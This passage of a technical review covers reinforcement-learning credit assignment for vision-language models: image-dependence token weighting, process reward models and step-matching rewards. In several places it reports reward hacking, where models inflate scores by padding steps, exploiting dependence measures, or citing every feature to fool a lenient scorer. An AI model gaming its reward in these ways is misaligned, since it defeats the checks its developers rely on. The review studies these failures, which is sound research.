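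To separate the types, PDCR compares each step's log-probability given the real image with its log-probability given a white one, then picks the threshold that splits the scores into the two tightest groups. The split agreed with GPT-5's labels for 76.2% of steps, only about 7 points more than the roughly 69% agreement from calling every step textual.

The next table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

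| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Scaled together (PACR) | 44.4% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| Scaled in two random groups | 44.1% | 52.3% | not tested |
| PDCR | 45.2% | 52.9% | 59.1% |

PDCR beat joint scaling by 0.6 to 0.8 points on all three models, and the random split shows that having two groups isn't enough by itself. But the gains are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. Separate scaling can also magnify noise. If a pool contained only two visual steps, with returns of 0.20 and 0.21, separate scaling would turn those returns into 0 and 1.

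### When a dependent word is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a word can depend strongly on the image and still be wrong, as the two scores of 0.37 showed. Giving more weight to image-dependent words concentrates credit on them without establishing that the credit is warranted.

The four K8 rollouts show when this does harm. Suppose the words that report K8's position pass VPPO's filter and the reasoning words don't. (I leave out the factor for the whole response.)

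| Rollout | GRPO, reading / reasoning | Filtered, reading / reasoning | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | +1 / +1 | +1 / 0 | Sound reasoning loses its credit |
| B: takes the wrong coordinate, but gets the right answer | +1 / +1 | +1 / 0 | Flawed reasoning loses its credit |
| C: misreads K8 | −1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Sound reasoning escapes blame |
| D: drops the minus sign | −1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Only the correct reading gets blame |

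The filter helps with C, where the reading was at fault, but makes D worse, because it puts all the blame on the correct reading and none on the step that caused the failure. Jiao and colleagues defend concentrating blame on image-dependent words on the grounds that these words are the most likely source of a misreading. That is reasonable when most failures are misreadings, but on the hard-to-solve question from earlier, the extra blame would often be undeserved.

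PDCR handles rollout D better. With the values in its example, the correct reading would get −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 and the wrong final step would get −0.7. But it can still reward a false statement. Reading K8 as (−1, −3) makes the correct answer, −1, more likely, so that misreading could earn a positive gain.

Some evidence links dependence on the image to accuracy. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found that truthful words in image captions depended on the image more, on average, than invented words did, as we would expect if invented words come mostly from language habits. Li and colleagues found that correct responses to geometry problems had representations closer to the image than incorrect responses did. But when Han and colleagues ranked eight responses per question by a similar measure, the highest-ranked group wasn't the most accurate. An average difference is also weak evidence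 about confident misreadings, the errors that matter most here.

The graph-coloring experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. In it, giving perception tokens more weight under GRPO made perception worse. The weights were much more extreme than VPPO's and applied to the whole transcript, so the result doesn't show that VPPO damages perception. The papers on VPPO, AT-RL and PDCR mainly report final-answer accuracy, which isn't enough to determine how these methods affect perception.

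### Attempts to meet the objection

*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It gives dependent words extra credit in favored responses but penalizes all words equally in disfavored ones. Rollout D's reading would get no more blame than under GRPO, but a misreading that happened to lead to the right answer would still get extra credit.

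OVC compares each token's internal features, including its similarity to the image, with the averages for rewarded and penalized responses. In a failed response, tokens that resemble those in successful responses are penalized less. Rollout D's reading could be penalized less, because A and B contain the same reading. In an ablation on four benchmarks, Han and colleagues got 60.4% with equal weights, 61.5% with weights based only on similarity to the image, and 62.7% with OVC, so similarity alone produced about half the gain. OVC still learns only from outcomes, so it would favor a misreading that usually earned reward.

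Other methods mask only the relevant part of the image, which makes the measure more specific. *Faithful-MR1* finds the words that change when the relevant region is masked, and rewards attention to the image at those words only if the answer is correct. *VisualFLIP* (2026) rewards dependence on the relevant region and beat ordinary GRPO in three of four categories. It did slightly worse on logic puzzles, where the answer often depended on a rule that a box around an object didn't cover. Both methods need someone to mark the regions, which gives up part of the labor saved by training only on final answers.

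### What the methods cost

The methods that don't use marked regions need only the images, questions and answers that ordinary training already uses, but they require extra computation. PAPO's second pass with a masked image made each training step 19% longer for the three-billion-parameter model and 42% longer for the seven-billion-parameter one. PDCR needs a little more computation than PACR, which takes about 1.5 times as much per step as GRPO, although the trained model writes shorter responses. OVC's extra passes take about 5% of each step.

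Jiao and colleagues report a time overhead of only 1.2% for AT-RL, but Li and colleagues point out that attention-based measures don't work with some of the software that speeds up training. AT-RL also ran out of memory in the eight-billion-parameter comparison. Li and colleagues' own measure uses neither attention nor masking, and it improved on GRPO by 3.7 points with a three-billion-parameter model.

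The model also can't learn to fool an outside judge, because there isn't one. It can still exploit the measure of how much its words depend on the image, as PAPO's collapse showed. *VisualFLIP* acknowledges that much longer training could lead its model to inflate the score with unrelated words.

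## Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score individual reasoning steps. Unlike the weighting methods above, it is meant to judge whether each step is correct.

The idea comes from text-only mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps for grade-school word problems. Both produced about the same number of right answers, but sound reasoning also required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that a PRM trained on human labels was better at picking out correct solutions to harder problems than a model trained on final answers. They used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

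*DeepSeekMath* trained a model with step scores in 2024, but DeepSeek left them out of R1 a year later. The R1 report explains that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. It also cites the risk that the model being trained will exploit the step scorer, as can happen with any learned reward model. The DeepSeek team still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

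### How a multimodal PRM gets its labels

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, labelled steps without human annotators:

1. Take a question with an image and a known answer, and sample four solutions.
2. Split each solution into at most 12 steps.
3. From the end of each step, have a model write 16 continuations, and check their final answers.
4. Label the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

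This produced about two million labelled steps, roughly 10% of them incorrect. The team then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict each step's label from the image, the question and the solution so far. A solution's score is the average predicted probability that its steps are correct.

Because the labels come from final answers, they can't fully separate a bad step from a hard remainder. If a continuation succeeds with probability $v$, the step gets an "incorrect" label with probability $(1-v)^{16}$. Here are three invented cases:

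| Step | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Chance of an "incorrect" label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, but the rest of the problem is hard | 5% | 44% |
| A misreading that the model sometimes corrects later | 10% | 19% |
| A misreading on a four-option question, followed by a guess | 25% | 1% |

The sound step is the most likely of the three to get an "incorrect" label. The PRM's training data therefore contains the same ambiguity that Xiong and colleagues proved for perceptions. Requiring more than one successful continuation would catch more misreadings but also reject more sound steps. When Wang and colleagues tried a higher threshold, the PRM got worse.

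Comparing the success rate before and after a step should work better, because on a hard question the rate is low both before and after a sound step. This change is close to the advantage that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved to be a valid process reward. But a PRM trained on such labels chose among eight answers with 37.4% accuracy, against 41.1% with the simpler labels. The team attributes this to noise, which is plausible because, with 16 continuations each, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

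In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini judge each step with access to the image. On incorrect samples, its labels agreed with continuation-based labels only about 20% of the time. This disagreement doesn't show which labels were right, but process reward models trained on o4-mini's labels chose better answers than those trained on continuation-based labels, even when the latter used stricter thresholds.

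Their solutions also separate perception from reasoning, and 86% of the errors the judge found were in perception. More than two-thirds of the samples came from RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles, so perception errors may make up a smaller share elsewhere.

A third way to get labels is to insert errors into correct solutions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to change a condition in a correct solution, as if it had misread the figure, and continue from there. Every step from the change onward is labelled incorrect, whatever the final answer. The paper combined about 302,000 of these solutions with 773,000 labelled mainly from continuations. Without the inserted misreadings, accuracy on MathVision fell from 33.1% to 30.5% when the reward model was used to choose among eight answers.

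### Choosing among finished answers

The evidence for PRMs is strongest when they are used only to select answers. Wang and colleagues had several models answer each question eight times and kept the solution with the highest PRM score. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 46.0% to 51.9% for a 78-billion-parameter InternVL model, and from 41.4% to 45.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

To test whether the step labels mattered, the process reward model (PRM) was compared with a second scorer trained on nearly the same data with one label per solution. When choosing among eight answers from an eight-billion-parameter InternVL model, the PRM beat this whole-solution scorer by 1.5 points and majority voting by 2.4. With 128 answers, its leads grew to 4.3 and 3.1 points. The whole-solution scorer did worse with 128 answers than with 64, perhaps because a larger pool contains more bad solutions that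 it overrates.

Ong and colleagues got a different result with their own PRMs. Although they trained the PRMs on steps, scoring a complete solution once did two to three points better than averaging the step scores. Using the PRM to pick each next step as the model wrote worked worst, and on hard puzzles it could do worse than using no PRM. For Gemma3-27B, majority voting did about as well as the PRM. So part of the benefit may come from having a trained critic rather than from scoring each step separately.

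They also tested whether labels for perception errors help. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, using their seven-billion-parameter PRM to choose answers.

| Model that writes the answers | No PRM | PRM trained without perception errors | Full PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0% | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
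| Gemma3-27B | 51.8% | 58.3% | 59.2% |

The full PRM did better for all four models, especially the smaller ones. But leaving out perception errors also removes most of the error examples, so some of the difference may come from having fewer errors of any kind to learn from. A more direct test used 1,000 correct image descriptions and 1,000 with one subtle error. The PRMs trained without perception errors approved nearly everything, while the full seven-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 score of 70.3. (F1 balances missed errors against false alarms, and approving everything scores 33.3 here.)

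Process reward models may not transfer well between models and prompts. When Ong and colleagues used VisualPRM to choose answers from four Qwen and Gemma models, MathVista scores fell by one to two points. Wang and colleagues had reported a 2.5-point gain on the same benchmark for one of those models.

### Matching steps to a reference solution

Using step scores in training is harder, because the model adapts to whatever the scorer rewards. Most of the methods below combine the step scores into one reward per response and give every token the same advantage. These methods can favor a well-reasoned response over a badly reasoned one, but they don't give the good steps in a response more credit than the bad ones.

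Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, score reasoning steps by matching text instead of using a learned scorer. GPT-4 extracts key steps from a reference solution and rewrites each in several equivalent forms, and a program searches the response for them. The response receives 0.1 times the share of key steps found, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. It receives another point if it describes the image, reasons and answers in that order.

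For the K8 question, the key steps might be "K8 is at (−1, −1)" and "its x-coordinate is −1". Rollout A contains both, B and D contain only the first, and C contains neither. Without the layout point, the rewards are 1.10 for A, 1.05 for B, 0.05 for D and 0 for C, which give advantages of +1.05, +0.95, −0.95 and −1.05, respectively. D's correct reading is penalized almost as much as before.

The key steps matter more when every answer is wrong, since ordinary GRPO then provides no learning signal. If just one of four wrong responses contains a key step, that response gets an advantage of +1.73. The method was designed for this problem because small models often fail on every attempt.

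After the same supervised warm-up, training with these rewards reached 63.5% on MathVista, compared with 62.3% for an outcome-only reward. That is a small difference for single runs on one benchmark. The paper's main comparison shows a larger gap, an average of 57.1% against 51.4%, but the GRPO model there had no warm-up.

*StructReward* also matches responses to a reference, and gives the matches much more weight. The reference for each problem is one solution from the VisualPRM dataset, with only the steps labelled correct. The model puts a result in a box after each step. A program compares these results with the reference results in order, and each reference result can match only once. With $f$ for format, $a$ for a right answer, $m$ for the share of the response's steps that match, and $c$ for agreement between the last step and the final answer, the reward is

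$$R = 0.10f + 0.25a + 0.75\,a\,m\,(1+0.15c)$$

A well-formatted wrong answer receives 0.10, however good its steps are. A right answer receives 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference, and 1.21 if they all match and the final answer agrees with them. This scoring separates right answers by their steps, but it can penalize valid alternatives to the reference. If seven of eight responses follow the reference and the eighth reaches the right answer by another sound route with no matching results, its advantage is −2.65.

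The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After the full StructReward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.2% | 70.6% |

We can't tell how much of this came from the step reward, because no run used an outcome-only reward in its place. The training also included fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and exercises in judging responses and finding errors. Removing either kind of exercise lowered the four-billion-parameter model's score by about a point.

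### Penalizing a sudden drop in step scores

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports two attempts to use its PRM's scores directly. One added the average step score to the answer reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both ended with lower accuracy than plain GRPO, and the responses became shorter.

The researchers trace the shortening to the labels. Steps that follow an error rarely lead to a right answer, so the PRM learns to give low scores to later steps in general. A model can then raise its average score by writing fewer steps.

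They found that the PRM could still rank responses and locate errors during training, even though its raw scores made a poor reward. Their method, PS-GRPO, therefore uses only the largest relative drop between neighboring scores:

$$\delta=\max_j\frac{s_j-s_{j+1}}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of step $j$. A right answer earns 1 if $\delta$ is below 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer earns 0. Step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 contain a drop of 62.5%, so the answer would lose half its reward. Using the drop also helps with the ambiguity in the labels, because a hard question that gets low scores throughout doesn't trigger the penalty.

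If the PRM detects rollout B's mix-up of the two coordinates, the K8 rewards become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C and D. B's advantage falls from +1 to +0.30, so its lucky answer gets much less credit. D's correct reading still gets −0.90, because the method ignores the steps of wrong answers.

PS-GRPO improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by a relative 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO on the same data. The starting model averaged 54.7% and the final one 58.2%. When the penalty removed the whole reward, the average was only 56.3%, about what plain GRPO's 3.1% gain implies. The PRM helped when it removed part of the reward, but it was not accurate enough to cancel the reward for a correct final answer.

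*SophiaVL-R1* (2025) also limits how much training relies on a learned scorer. Its reward model gives the reasoning one overall score. Training multiplies this score by a trust weight, which falls when reasoning that leads to wrong answers scores higher than reasoning that leads to right ones. Training also reduces the score's influence over time, so the answer check dominates later.

### Scoring steps by what follows them

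*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) samples continuations during training instead of using a process reward model (PRM). For each of up to six steps in a response, the current model writes four continuations, and the step's score is the share that reach the right answer. The process reward is the average of these scores. The scores can't go out of date, because the model being trained writes the continuations.

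Suppose three of four continuations succeed after rollout D locates K8, and none succeed after it drops the minus sign. The two steps' average success rate is 0.375, which should give D some credit for its reading. But the method replaces any average below 0.5 with a small penalty, meant to discourage shallow steps, so D would lose that credit.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 19,000 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO on 1,250 prompts. The table shows average accuracy on four video benchmarks.

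| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 53.8% |
| Then outcome reward | 57.6% |
| Then outcome and process rewards | 57.9% |
| Then process reward only | 59.7% |

The process reward scored 2.2 points higher than the outcome reward and did better on all four benchmarks. This comparison is cleaner than the one for StructReward, but the process reward uses more computation. With four responses per question, it can require 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 extra continuations. A run that used the same computation for more ordinary rollouts would show whether the step scores themselves helped.

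The reward also scores each step by the success rate after it instead of the change in that rate. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed that using the success rate this way can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a response has three steps with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.67. If the model adds three steps that only restate the solution, each also scores 1 and the average rises to 0.83. If steps were scored by the change in success rate, the added steps would each score 0. The limit of six scored steps restricts this padding but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

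### A PRM that did not reduce inconsistency

Higher accuracy doesn't show that step scores make the reasoning more reliable. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested whether they do by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the same data under four rewards, using eight rollouts per question. One reward checked only the final answer. The other three each added one thing to that check, which was either (1) a process reward model (PRM), (2) a language model that scored each response separately, or (3) a language model that ranked the right answers against each other.

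The process reward model (PRM) was the seven-billion-parameter model from Ong and colleagues. It marked each reasoning step true or false, and the average of these marks had the same weight in the reward as a correct final answer. A judge model then checked whether the trained models' final answers followed from their reasoning, using 500 questions from each of five benchmarks.

Under the outcome-only reward, the share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The PRM kept this share from growing much but didn't meaningfully reduce it. The table shows the final results. I calculated the last column from the other two.

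| Training | Right answers | Right and consistent | Share of right answers that were inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 3% |
| Outcome-only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 12% |
| With PRM | 49.1% | 46.8% | 5% |
| With separate scores from a language model | 53.8% | 52.3% | 3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 2% |

Outcome-only training added 4.6 points of accuracy, but almost none of the gain came from answers that followed from the reasoning. Training with the PRM avoided most of the inconsistency but also lost nearly all of the accuracy gain. By the stricter measure, the PRM-trained model scored slightly below the untrained model.

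Jia and colleagues think the PRM became less reliable as the trained model began to write responses unlike those in the PRM's training data. This fits their observation that the PRM helped early on and less later. The design of the reward may also have contributed. A wrong answer whose steps all pass earns 1, the same as a right answer whose steps all fail, so the model can gain as much from high PRM scores as from correct answers. Adding average step scores to the reward had also failed in the experiments that led to PS-GRPO.

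The PRM was also poorly suited to catching inconsistency because, as the paper defines it, it scores the reasoning without the final answer. If the reasoning concludes "−11" and the model then answers "10", every step could still pass. The language-model judges also received the answer, as did the consistency judge in Faithful GRPO, which cut inconsistency to 1.7%. The result is good evidence against adding this PRM's average score to the reward, but weaker evidence against step scoring in general.

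### Ranking the right answers

The most successful reward in the comparison doesn't score steps. A text-only model, gpt-oss-20b, receives the question and all the responses with right answers, and sorts them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. With $n$ right answers, each response gets

$$\frac{\text{number ranked below it}+\tfrac12\,(\text{number tied with it})}{n-1}$$

The method subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to the ordinary reward of 1. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the judge ranks one of them first, two tied in the middle and one last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four wrong answers get 0. The group average is 0.5, so the worst of the right answers gets an advantage of zero, and the wrong answers get a negative advantage.

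Ranking also needs only one judge call per question instead of one per response. When Jia and colleagues repeated the scoring four times, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 for ranking and 0.026 for scoring each response separately. Ranking's variance may be lower partly because wrong answers always get a ranking score of zero.

However, the judge doesn't see the image. The instructions for separate scoring tell the judge not to treat plausible references to the image as errors, and the ranking judge can't check them either. A response that misreads the image but reasons coherently and reaches the right answer could rank first. More generally, rewarding reasoning for how it reads can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but reveals less about how the model reached the answer.

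### When the step scorer is wrong

Measuring how far a scorer's errors misdirect training is hard with images, because nobody has a perfect scorer for comparison. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a text-only task with a perfect scorer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request described by ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's access level. A four-billion-parameter language model explains the decision by citing features. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

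The true score penalizes both missing and irrelevant features. If three features matter and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight, including those three, it scores about 0.55.

The team trained the model for 150 steps with the exact scorer and with seven kinds of flawed scorer, and recorded the true score throughout. The model started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

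| Scorer used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
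| Checks only that the needed features are present | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two scorers ignore irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, the scorer that checked only whether the features were enough gave a score of 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The decision-only scorer failed for a different reason. Almost every response already had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

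Scores that were slightly too high or too low did little harm when the scorer still ranked explanations correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations. This rate, together with whether the scorer was too generous or too harsh, predicted which kind of failure would follow. At the same rate of misranking, generous scorers did an estimated 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones, though the 95% interval is 1.7 to 7.3.

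The team repeated the work with different software, models and settings. In all ten repeat comparisons, the scorer that checked only whether the features were enough led to a lower final score than the exact scorer, and the gap was clear in seven. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the team couldn't explain why it was smaller.

The language model's good result doesn't show that model judges are generally safe, because it comes from one run and the model only had to identify which features an explanation cited. A program decided whether those were the right features, a judgment that a PRM for images has to make itself.

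The padding result applies more directly to the multimodal methods. *R1-VL* rewards the key steps a response contains without penalizing wrong or irrelevant ones, so a model could raise its reward by adding guesses. *StructReward* divides by the number of steps, which discourages padding, but a response with a single matching step gets the full step reward even if it skips the rest of the solution. Neither paper reports that its model learned to exploit its reward in this way.

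Researchers could run the same kind of audit on generated plots like the K8 ones, whose coordinates are all known. Before using a PRM in training, they could give it pairs of responses that reach the same answer, one from a correct reading and one from a misreading, and count how often it scores the misreading higher.
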